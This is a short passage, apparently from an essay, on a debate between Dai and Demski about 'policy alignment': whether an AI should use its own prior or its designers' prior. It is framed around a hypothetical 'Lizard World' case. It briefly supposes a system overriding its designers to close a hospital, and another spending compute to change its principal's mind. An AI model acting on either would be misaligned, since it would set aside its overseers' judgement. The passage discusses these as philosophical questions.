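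A system may know more than we do about digits of pi, lottery numbers and the weather, but none of this shows how much weight Lizard World should have had before anyone observed anything. In a comment on *Policy Alignment*, Dai said that the choice between an AI's prior and ours depends mostly on what probabilities are. If they are something objective, such as how much existence each world has, he would want an AI to use its greater intellect to find the correct prior. If they measure how much he cares about each world, he might want it to learn his. On the first view, a system that discovered that Lizard World had a weight of 0.05 would be right to close the hospital, and its designers would have been mistaken. On the second, the only weight it could discover is how much its designers care about Lizard World.

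Dai was also very confused about what his own prior should be. He said he might happily change it if someone solved enough philosophical problems for him, so it might contain nothing he would want an AI to copy uncritically. Demski answered that a system acting on Dai's prior would take this into account and might use much of its computing power to look for arguments that would change his mind. But he saw a similar problem with fixing any reasoner's present state forever, and said he believed in policy alignment only as far as he believed in updateless decision theory, "which is not entirely".
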